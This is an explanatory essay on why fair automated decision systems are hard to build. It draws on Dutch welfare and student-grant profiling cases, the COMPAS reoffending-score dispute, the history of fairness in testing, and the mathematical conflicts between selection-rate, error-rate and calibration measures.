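# Why fair automated decision systems are hard to build, and whose interests they serve

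## How automated decision systems work and what equal treatment can mean

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Judges consult them before deciding whether to hold an arrested person until trial, and welfare offices use them to choose whose claims to investigate. Most of these systems predict how likely some outcome is, such as a missed repayment or an incorrect claim, and the institution acts on the prediction.

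Concern about the fairness of such predictions is older than machine learning. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) cites work from the 1960s onward in which psychometricians, who study mental and educational tests, asked whether tests that predict school or job performance are fair to the people who take them. The question is still unsettled, partly because people who agree on all the facts about a system can still mean different things by equal treatment.

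### One application, from form to investigation

In 2023 Amsterdam tested a program called Smart Check on incoming welfare applications, and the city disclosed an unusual amount about how the program worked.

Smart Check first took in data on the applicant's address and housing, earlier benefits, assets and income, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of software that Dutch authorities use. The model used 15 such inputs, or features. None named the applicant's sex or ethnic background, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained the code.

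The model combined the features into a single score for how strongly the application seemed to merit investigation. The city had set a threshold of 0.56. Applications that scored above it were flagged, and those that scored below it went on to ordinary processing, though staff who noticed something odd could still refer them.

A flag alone did not stop the money. One enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved a closer look, a second investigated it, and an income office employee made the final decision. The city's entry therefore describes the process as free of automated decision-making, which is reasonable if it refers to who signed the refusal. But the software largely determined who was investigated, and an investigation affected applicants even if no refusal followed, because investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

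The threshold need not be a fixed number. Rotterdam used a model with 315 inputs to score and rank all its welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports found that the city selected an average of about 1,000 people from the top of the list for investigation. Under a ranking, whether a person is selected also depends on everyone else's scores.

### Written rules and trained models

Smart Check's developers trained the model on records of past investigations rather than writing down what makes an application suspicious. A learning program identified which combinations of features in those records had gone with which verdicts.

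Other systems apply rules that people wrote in advance. Since October 2025, Amsterdam has used one to test whether a household's income is low enough for certain benefits. The Algorithm Register's *Determination of income class for poverty benefits* describes the whole procedure. The program retrieves the household's income from work and benefits, adds it up, and compares the total with a limit, which is 130 percent of the legal minimum wage for adults' benefits and 150 percent for children's. Anyone with the payslips can redo the sum. City staff did so and reported that wherever their results differed from the program's, the mistake was in the hand calculation.

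*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes risks even in systems that follow written rules. Programmers make errors when they turn policy into code, or fill gaps in the policy with their own guesses. A rule can also use only the facts that its designers included as inputs. In one system for allotting state-paid home care, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a client because the client was an amputee.

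A written rule can also be based on a guess about people. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, tried to catch students who wrongly claimed a grant for living away from home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe how it used a hand-written formula to turn a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home into a risk score between 0 and 180. Like Smart Check, the method used a score and a threshold, but it involved no machine learning.

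### Counting right and wrong flags

Any system that flags people can be right or wrong both when it flags someone and when it does not. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit, 100 of the applications contain a serious error, and the software flags 240.

| | Application incorrect | Application correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 760 |
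| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all applications that are incorrect, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent. The false positive rate is the share of correct applications that the software wrongly flagged, 180 of 900, or 20 percent. The false negative rate is the share of incorrect applications that it missed, 40 of 100, or 40 percent. Precision is the share of flagged applications that are actually incorrect, 60 of 240, or 25 percent.

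So a correct application has an 80 percent chance of not being flagged, yet three of every four flagged applications are correct, because correct applications outnumber incorrect ones nine to one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The software gets 780 of the 1,000 cases right, while an office that flagged nobody would get 900 right but miss every incorrect application.

Raising the threshold flags fewer blameless people but lets more incorrect applications through. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is, and decision theory gives the exact relationship. Let F be the harm of flagging a correct application, M the harm of missing an incorrect one, and p the probability that a given application is incorrect. The expected harm is (1 − p)F from flagging and pM from not flagging, so flagging does less expected harm when p is greater than F/(F + M). If the two harms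 are equal, the threshold is one half, which is the standard case in *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook. An office that considers a needless investigation three times as bad as a missed error should flag nobody below 0.75, provided that its score really is a probability. Every threshold therefore implies a view of how the two harms compare, even if nobody in the office has stated one.

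In practice, much of the table is blank because offices investigate few of the people they score. Holstege and colleagues examined two years of DUO data covering 298,882 students, but DUO had manually established the true outcome for only 3,179 of them.

### What "bias" and "equal treatment" can mean

Someone who calls a system biased may mean that it has a statistical, legal or moral problem. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, distinguish these by using "bias" in an older, neutral sense, to mean any deviation from a standard. A system is statistically biased if its estimates are systematically off, legally biased if it departs from what the law permits, and morally biased if it departs from how people ought to be treated.

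Sometimes a system has to fail one of these tests. Suppose a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex, on which the law restricts differential treatment) helps predict the outcome. Using it may break the law, but leaving it out discards relevant information and makes the model's estimates less accurate than they could be.

Better data can correct some of this bias. When police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest records overstate that group's offending, and a more accurate measure of crime would fix the error. According to Mitchell and colleagues, measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical bias, but the data would still reflect what many people consider unjust social conditions and unjust choices about what to define as a crime. They call this societal bias and doubt that a technical remedy exists for some of it.

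The legal sense divides further into disparate treatment and disparate impact, a distinction from US employment law that *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* applies to software. Disparate treatment means formally treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and the legal term also covers intentional discrimination. Disparate impact means that outcomes differ between groups under a rule that is neutral on its face, even if nobody intended the difference. It closely resembles indirect discrimination in European law, where an institution can defend its rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

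"Equal treatment", like "bias", has several meanings. It can mean applying the same rule to everyone, as Amsterdam did when it used its 0.56 cutoff for all applicants. It can also mean equal accuracy, so that an immigrant with a correct application is no more likely to be wrongly flagged than anyone else with a correct application. Or it can mean equal results, with the same share of each group flagged. Researchers have turned the last two meanings into dozens of formal measures.

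Applying a single rule to everyone does not guarantee equal accuracy or equal results, and groups can get equal results without being judged by the same standard. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a model can favor a group on one feature and mark it down on another, so that the two effects cancel out overall. The group then receives its proportionate share, even though the model applies a different standard to its members than to everyone else.

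### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Hiding the protected attribute from the software is an obvious remedy for discrimination, but it does not remove differences between groups, because other permitted data, known as proxies, carry the same information. Researchers call this remedy fairness through unawareness. It does stop a model from using the attribute openly, and the law sometimes requires it. US lenders, for example, may not use protected attributes in credit scores.

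A hypothetical city has two postcodes, with 1,000 benefit applicants in each. In the north, 800 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and 200 to the majority; in the south the numbers are reversed. The city's model uses postcode but not ethnicity. Because past records contain more incorrect applications from the north, it flags 30 percent of northern applicants and 10 percent of southern ones, at the same rate for both groups within each postcode. Overall, it flags 260 of the 1,000 minority applicants (240 in the north and 20 in the south) and 140 of the 1,000 majority applicants (60 in the north and 80 in the south).

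An official wants to check whether the model is fair. The files show 300 flags in the north and 100 in the south. They would show the same counts in a second city where each postcode was half minority and half majority, and there the model would flag 20 percent of both groups. The official would need the applicants' ethnicity to tell the two cities apart, but the first city deleted it in order to be fair.

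Deleting the postcode as well might help in a toy city, but real datasets contain many weak proxies that can be combined. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing. A visit to one website reveals very little about a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such hints, which together can reveal it. Proxies also tend to contain information the institution can legitimately use, so removing them all can make its predictions much less accurate.

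The course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, from Stanford's MS&E 125, simulates the problem with 5,000 invented people in two groups whose true outcome rates differ by 10.5 percentage points. A model that used group membership, a measure of underlying ability and a postcode-like proxy reproduced that gap. A model that used only the proxy widened it to 14.7 points. This comparison makes unawareness, the practice of leaving out group membership, look a little worse than it is, because the second model also left out the ability measure. Had it kept that measure, the gap would have narrowed, but the proxy would have stopped it from closing.

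DUO scored students with a formula that contained nothing about ethnicity. But students with a non-European migration background more often took vocational courses and lived near their parents, and both raised the score. The formula rated them high risk twice as often as it did students of Dutch descent, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In 2024 the Dutch government apologized and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

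The proof took so long partly because EU privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, so the first investigators had to work from surnames. Firm numbers came only when the national statistics office supplied totals by country of birth and origin. Holstege and colleagues have tested a tool for auditors who lack such data. It sorts people into clusters by their other characteristics and searches for clusters that the system treats differently. Among the 2014 students, it found one cluster in which the formula rated 50 percent as high risk, compared with 3 percent in the least affected cluster. This gives auditors a useful place to start, but the tool sorted students by the same three inputs that made up the score, so it was almost bound to find the people the score targeted. The statistics office's figures were still needed to estimate that 41 percent of the first cluster had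 a non-European background, compared with 10 percent of the least affected one.

In June 2026, a Dutch state commission advised public bodies to stop data-driven profiling because filtering people by postcode, education or income so easily leads to unlawful discrimination, according to *State Commission* in Cursor, the Eindhoven university newspaper. Stopping this profiling probably would not have been enough to protect DUO's students. After the formula rated students' risk, human investigators looked through students' social media and chose whom to visit at home. They selected students with a migration background 6.2 times as often as other students, Erasmus Magazine reports. The ratio was 1.8 even among students the formula had rated low risk, so the formula cannot fully explain the disparity. The statistics office pointed out that work instructions, such as one to leave out student housing,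 could produce a similar pattern, so prejudice may not fully explain it either.

### Why institutions automate

Institutions turn to software partly because human deciders make mistakes. Before Smart Check, Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly sent women for investigation more often than men. Another reason is volume. DUO had nearly 250,000 grant holders to consider in 2014 alone, and no agency can visit that many homes. Institutions also want to reduce costs. Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them, which would spare honest applicants and help keep welfare affordable. A program also applies the same rule every time, whereas two caseworkers may decide the same file differently, and one caseworker may decide it differently in a different week. Defenders add that scores can predict better than people do.

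Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept much of the case for consistency but object to the usual comparison between a program and a lone official. Institutions rarely left high-stakes decisions to one person's judgment. They knew that officials are erratic, so they required written procedures, reasons for each decision and a chance to appeal. Software that replaces the official can remove those protections too. Consistency also spreads mistakes. A careless inspector harms the people whose files that inspector handles, while DUO's formula scored more than 350,000 students.

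## Three measures of equal treatment between groups

According to *Classification*, only three of the dozens of formal measures of equal treatment are fundamentally different from one another. The first compares how often the system flags people in each group, the second compares how often it is wrong about them, and the third compares how often people with the same score turn out to have the predicted outcome.

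Defining the three measures exactly takes some notation. A is the group a person belongs to. Y is the outcome, 1 if it is true of the person and 0 if not. R is the score, and D is the decision, 1 if the system flags the person and 0 if not. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(D = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the system flags someone in group a, which is the share of group a that it flags.

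### Equal selection rates

Equal selection rates, also called independence or demographic parity, require the system to flag or choose the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

When a system produces a score, this measure requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, so that the same share of each group scores above any given threshold.

The formula does not use the outcome Y, which is its main attraction for people who distrust the outcome data. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an institution may never observe the outcome, or may measure it less accurately for one group. Even accurate measurements can reflect societal bias. Some decisions are also good or bad for a person regardless of the outcome. For example, almost everyone would rather await trial at home than in jail.

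Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on performance ratings from managers who underrated women. The model will choose too few women, and checking its predictions against the same ratings will not reveal the problem. Comparing the shares of male and female applicants it chooses might reveal it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this measure well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

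If a disease is three times as common in one group as in another, a clinic that refers equal shares of both for treatment will either treat healthy people in one group or turn away sick people in the other. Equal shares can also hide differences in how carefully people are selected. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires the same proportion of two groups but selects diligently in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees perform worse on average, which gives their group a bad track record. This can happen without malice, because the company may have more experience with one group and so judge its members better.

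### Equal error rates

Equal error rates, also called separation or equalized odds, compare people whose true outcomes are the same:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The first line makes the false positive rates equal across groups, and the second makes the false negative rates equal. The system may flag a larger share of one group than of another, as long as people with the same true outcome have the same chance of being flagged.

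Any imperfect system harms some people by mistake, and this measure reflects the moral idea that the risk of that harm should not depend on group membership. Mitchell and colleagues associate it with the view of the "innocent" defendant. The measure suits pretrial detention, where someone who would have stayed out of trouble may lose a job or a home, and the score's accuracy on average is no comfort to them. Reporting error rates by group also gives institutions a reason to collect better data on the people they misjudge most.

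Sometimes only one kind of error matters much. In hiring, the main concern may be rejecting qualified applicants. Equality of opportunity is a weaker requirement that addresses this concern by giving qualified members of every group the same chance of selection.

Equalizing error rates seems wrong when it requires holding people to different standards. Suppose a clinic offers a biopsy to anyone whose risk of a particular cancer is above 10 percent, and the cancer is more common among older patients. A larger share of healthy older patients will usually score above 10 percent too, so their false positive rate will be higher. The clinic could even out the rates by using a higher threshold for older patients and a lower one for younger patients. But then a 70-year-old with a 12 percent risk might go home untested while a 40-year-old with an 8 percent risk had a biopsy, and it is hard to see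 how this is fair to either of them.

The measure also depends on the outcome data. If the records of who was guilty or qualified are skewed, a system can have equal error rates when measured against those records and still be wrong more often about one group.

### Sufficiency and calibration

Sufficiency compares people who have the same score:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

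Once an official knows a person's score, learning the person's group adds nothing to the prediction. Calibration within groups is stricter, because the score must also be the correct probability:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every group a and every score r

If a score is calibrated, the outcome is true for 30 percent of the people in each group who score 30 percent. A score from 1 to 10 can satisfy sufficiency but cannot be calibrated in this sense, because a 7 is not a probability. The difference is small in practice, because an analyst can make a sufficient score calibrated by replacing each value with the share of people at that value for whom the outcome was true. Chouldechova, like many writers, uses "calibration" to mean sufficiency, the looser requirement.

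A risk score should mean the same thing in every group because someone has to read it and act on it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observe that if the same score meant a higher risk in one group, the decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group. In Broward County, Florida, the same rating from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, meant different risks for women and men. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with the same rating. A judge who assumed that the rating meant the same risk for both sexes would have overestimated the danger from women.

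A score can be perfectly calibrated even if it uses almost no information about the person. Suppose 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would miss a loan repayment, and a bank gives each person their group's rate as a score. These scores are calibrated. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above 40 percent, it refuses the whole first group, including the half who would have repaid, and accepts the whole second group.

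Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. *Classification* describes an ordinary model trained on US census data to predict income, with no adjustment for fairness. The model's scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibrated scores are useful because they can be read the same way for each group, but calibration is not evidence that anyone took special care over fairness.

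Equal precision at one threshold, or predictive parity, is easy to mistake for calibration:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Precision is calculated over everyone above the threshold, however far above it they are. Suppose a system flags 200 people in each of two groups, all with calibrated scores of either 60 or 90 percent. In the first group, 100 people have each score, so the predicted outcome occurs for 60 + 90 = 150 of them and precision is 75 percent. In the second group, 180 people score 60 percent and only 20 score 90 percent, so the outcome occurs for 108 + 18 = 126 and precision is 63 percent. Each score means the same thing in both groups, but precision differs by 12 percentage points because more of the flagged people in the first group have the higher score.

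Conversely, two groups can have equal precision even though the same score means something different in each group, provided the differences above the threshold cancel out. Precision also excludes people below the threshold.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) and sold it to courts and prison services across the United States. A defendant answers a questionnaire on arrival at the jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. It labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

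ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They matched each person to court records up to April 2016 by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 of these matches at random, 3.75 percent were wrong.

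They counted people as reoffending if the records showed a new arrest within two years, not including traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. An arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime, but both sides used it. They called anyone with a medium or high score "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in those scores. They had two full years of records for 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

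| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that the software was biased against Black defendants, based mainly on its error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to be labeled low risk.

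Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. The company mainly argued that a higher-risk label was about equally likely to be right for either race, as the precision figures show. It considered the unequal error rates a natural result of scoring groups with different distributions of risk. Mitchell and colleagues explain this position by noting that a judge who reads a score does not yet know who will reoffend, and so can group people only by their scores.

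That September, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the score on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They compared white and Black defendants who had the same risk label. Among those rated low risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants reoffended. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent for high risk. The labels therefore meant roughly the same thing for both races, though they slightly understated the recorded reoffending of Black defendants.

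Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. But the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to nearly three, so the choice of threshold does not explain the disparity. They objected, too, that Northpointe had developed the reoffending scale for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That may be a good reason for Broward County not to have used it this way, but the defendants in the data did receive those scores.

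ProPublica replied to Northpointe's criticisms in July. It accepted that the scores were about equally predictive but argued that defendants should care about something else. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that a system could look unbiased to the sentencing judge and still be biased from the defendant's perspective.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* contained two errors, neither of which changes the counts in the table. It gave 45 percent as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the software had misclassified, but that figure is the share of Black non-reoffenders whom the software had rated higher-risk. It also said that among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants, which contradicts ProPublica's own precision figures. This claim relied on likelihood ratios, which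 measure how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending. A higher score raised the odds by a factor of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but white defendants' odds were lower to begin with.

Those counts support both sides. The software wrongly rated 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica divided these numbers by everyone of the same race who did not reoffend, and got 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Northpointe's measure divides them by everyone of the same race with a higher-risk label, which gives 37 and 41 percent. Both calculations are correct, but Black defendants fare much worse on the first and white defendants fare slightly worse on the second. In their own terms, Kleinberg and colleagues say the critics had shown that COMPAS failed two conditions of fairness, one for people who reoffend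 and one for people who do not, and its defenders had shown that it met a third, calibration.

Chouldechova reanalyzed data on the same 6,150 Black and white defendants and confirmed both findings. The score was approximately calibrated, in her looser sense, and its precision was similar for both groups at the thresholds that mattered in the dispute, but its error rates differed at every threshold. She also proved that a score with equal precision could not also have had equal error rates, because recorded reoffending was 51 percent among Black defendants and 39 percent among white defendants.

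Criminal history accounted for only part of the disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The gap in false positive rates also remained among people with few prior offenses.

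What this costs a defendant depends on what the court does with the label. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives everyone with a higher-risk label the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between the races is then

(maximum − minimum) × (false positive rate of Black defendants − false positive rate of white defendants)

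If the two sentences are 12 months apart, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half extra months on average, based on the gap in the Broward error rates (12 × 0.214). If a court instead used the label to offer drug treatment or help finding work, Black defendants would get more of the help because of the same gap.

Neither side asked for equal selection rates. COMPAS also failed that test, rating 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants as higher risk.

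### The earlier debate over tests

Researchers who study educational and employment tests had already debated much of this. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, they began looking for ways to measure whether a test was unfair to Black applicants. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) matches the test researchers' definitions of fairness with the modern ones.

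In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. This definition is close to sufficiency. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. He proposed dividing the number of people selected from each group by the number who would succeed, and requiring the same ratio in every group. ProPublica made almost the same comparison 45 years later. It complained that COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants as higher risk when 51 percent reoffended, but only 35 percent of white defendants when 39 percent did. Thorndike's ratio is 1.14 for the Black defendants and 0.88 for the white defendants.

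Also in 1971, Richard Darlington expressed each of the competing definitions as the correlation it requires between a fair test and group membership. Suppose later success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test. Cleary's definition requires the test to have a correlation of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 with group membership. Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, related to equal error rates, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a fourth, related to equal selection rates, requires zero. No test can have all four correlations at once. The gap between Cleary's figure and the third widens as the test becomes less accurate.

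Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or group membership is unrelated to success. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) similarly proves that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score cannot satisfy any two of the three modern measures.

In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group, a criterion now called equality of opportunity. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick stated the requirement that both error rates be equal across groups, as well as a version of sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions. They recommended neither, because they thought institutions should instead state how much they valued each outcome, including the reduction of disadvantage, and choose the policy with the greatest expected benefit.

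Research on such formulas largely stopped soon afterward, partly because nobody could show which one to prefer, but institutions still had to choose. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group, which equalizes selection rates when employers apply the same percentile cutoff to everyone. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

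## Why the three measures conflict

In 1971, Darlington used correlations to prove that definitions of a fair test conflict. For systems that flag people, the conflict can be proved just by counting the people in each of the four cells of the outcome table. It arises regardless of who built the system or what data it uses.

### From four counts to one equation

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that the predicted outcome is true for Np of them. The system misses a share of these equal to the false negative rate (FNR), so the number of true positives is

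TP = Np × (1 − FNR)

If PPV (positive predictive value) stands for precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. At 60 percent precision, that means two wrong flags for every three right ones. The number of false positives is

FP = Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) divides this number by the N(1 − p) people for whom the outcome is false. N cancels, which leaves the identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS dispute:

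FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds in each group. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor on the right, the odds of the outcome, can differ between them. So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 benefit applicants, and 300 of A's applications and 100 of B's contain errors. In both groups, the software has a precision of 60 percent and catches 60 percent of the incorrect applications. In group A it flags 180 incorrect applications and 120 correct ones, so its false positive rate is 120 in 700, or 17.1 percent. In group B it flags 60 incorrect applications and 40 correct ones, so the rate is 40 in 900, or 4.4 percent. The first rate is 3.9 times the second because the odds that an application contains errors are 3.9 times as high in A (3/7)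 as in B (1/9). For COMPAS, the difference in odds alone would make this ratio about 1.6, and it is 1.9 in ProPublica's counts.

The office can choose which measure to give up. This table compares the rule above with two others. Each cell lists group A's figure first.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 / 100 | 250 / 150 | 70 / 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 / 40 | 70 / 90 | 28 / 36 |
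| Precision | 60% / 60% | 72% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
| False positive rate | 17.1% / 4.4% | 10% / 10% | 4% / 4% |
| False negative rate | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% | 86% / 46% |

Rule 2 sets both groups' false positive rates at 10 percent and still catches 60 percent of the errors. A flag is then right 72 percent of the time in group A and 40 percent in group B. Rule 3 keeps precision equal and also equalizes the false positive rates, but it misses 258 of group A's 300 incorrect applications, compared with 46 of group B's 100.

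The identity allows one exception, when precision is 100 percent. The middle factor is then zero, and so is the false positive rate in both groups, whatever their base rates. Such a system could miss 40 percent of the errors in each group and still have equal precision and equal error rates across the groups. But 14.6 percent of A's unflagged applications would be incorrect, compared with 4.3 percent of B's. The system would therefore still fail sufficiency, which requires unflagged applications to be equally likely to be incorrect in both groups.

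### Equal selection rates conflict with both

A system flags a share p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR of a group. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

Under Rule 2 the gap is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points, so the rule flags 250 people in one group and 150 in the other. When base rates differ, the gap closes only if the system flags incorrect applications no more often than correct ones, which would make it no better than choosing applications at random.

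Smola and Smola extend this result to systems that come close to meeting both measures but meet neither. They show that, for a yes-or-no decision, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the base-rate difference times (1 − FNR − FPR). Rule 2's total equals this minimum. An office can shift some of the disparity from one measure to the other, but it can reduce the total below that minimum only by flagging less accurately.

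Calibration conflicts with equal selection rates even more directly. A group's calibrated scores average to its base rate, so two groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. Even a perfect system would flag 300 people in group A and 100 in group B. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites an earlier proof that equal selection rates force a large error on at least one group when base rates differ. If the office flags 200 people in each group, it will miss at least 100 of A's incorrect applications and flag at least 100 of B's correct ones, however good the software is.

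### The theorem for scores

Many systems give out scores and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether a probability score could satisfy three conditions at once:

1. Calibration within groups: each score is the correct probability in both groups.
2. Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome is false have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.

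The second and third conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from flags to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

The proof needs only two equations. Let x be the average score of correct applications and y the average score of incorrect ones. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration fixes each group's total score: if 100 people score 30 percent, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them have incorrect applications. Adding up over all the scores, a group's total equals its number of incorrect applications. For groups A and B this gives

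700x + 300y = 300

900x + 100y = 100

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every correct application scores 0 and every incorrect one scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line, and many other values of x and y would solve them.

When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions but may not be useful. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets the conditions, but it does not help the office distinguish between people. Whether a more informative score exists depends on the data. If everyone with identical data must get the same score, determining whether a more informative one exists is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

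The theorem assumes a yes-or-no outcome and exact equality, but very little about how the scores are produced. The scorer may use group membership, randomize, and even know the true probability for every combination of data. The result also covers probability estimates by human experts, so replacing the software with a panel of judges would not avoid the conflict. The conflict does not depend on skewed records either. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test that estimates the chance of carrying it will violate at least one of the three conditions, even if every record is correct.

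### What calibration still permits

An institution that insists on calibration can still match one kind of error across groups. Rearranging the two equations above gives 1 − y = (7/3)x in group A and 1 − y = 9x in group B, where x is the average score of people who should score 0, and 1 − y is how far people who should score 1 fall short on average. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, treat x as a generalized false positive rate and 1 − y as a generalized false negative rate. A calibrated score must satisfy its group's equation, so both rates can match across the groups only if prediction is perfect. If x is 5 percent in both groups, incorrect applications score 88 percent on average in group A and 55 percent in group B.

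Pleiss and colleagues match one error rate between groups by starting with the best available calibrated score for each group. They then pick random members of the group with the lower error rate and replace their scores with that group's base rate. This keeps the scores calibrated and raises the group's error rate to match the other group's. They proved that no other method does this with fewer errors, provided the original scores can't be improved. They also found the result hard to defend, because it helps nobody in the group with the higher error rate and discards information about people chosen at random.

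In their test on income data, matching the false negative rates of women and men widened the gap in false positive rates. On heart disease data, they matched a weighted sum of both errors between middle-aged and older adults with almost no loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, they could not match even the false positive rates, because that would have required making white defendants' scores less accurate than giving every white defendant the group's base rate. They concluded that better data or better predictive features for Black defendants would do more good.

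*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that calibration and equal error rates can be combined in more cases if the score only has to be calibrated and the error rates only have to be equal for the decisions made from it. For example, suppose the office gives group A applicants a score of 72 percent if Rule 2 flags them and 16 percent if it doesn't, and gives group B applicants 40 percent and 4.7 percent. Each score equals the true share of incorrect applications among the applicants who receive it, so the scores are calibrated. Applying the same 30 percent threshold to both groups then reproduces Rule 2, which has equal error rates.

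This works only if precision in each group is at least as high as the threshold and the share of incorrect applications among the unflagged is below it. An office that considers both kinds of error equally harmful would set its threshold at 50 percent, and group B's precision of 40 percent would be too low. More informative data widens the range of thresholds that work. Reich and Vijaykumar report that on COMPAS their method removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. In a lending example, the lender made more profit and creditworthy applicants got more loans under their method than when sensitive data was left out.

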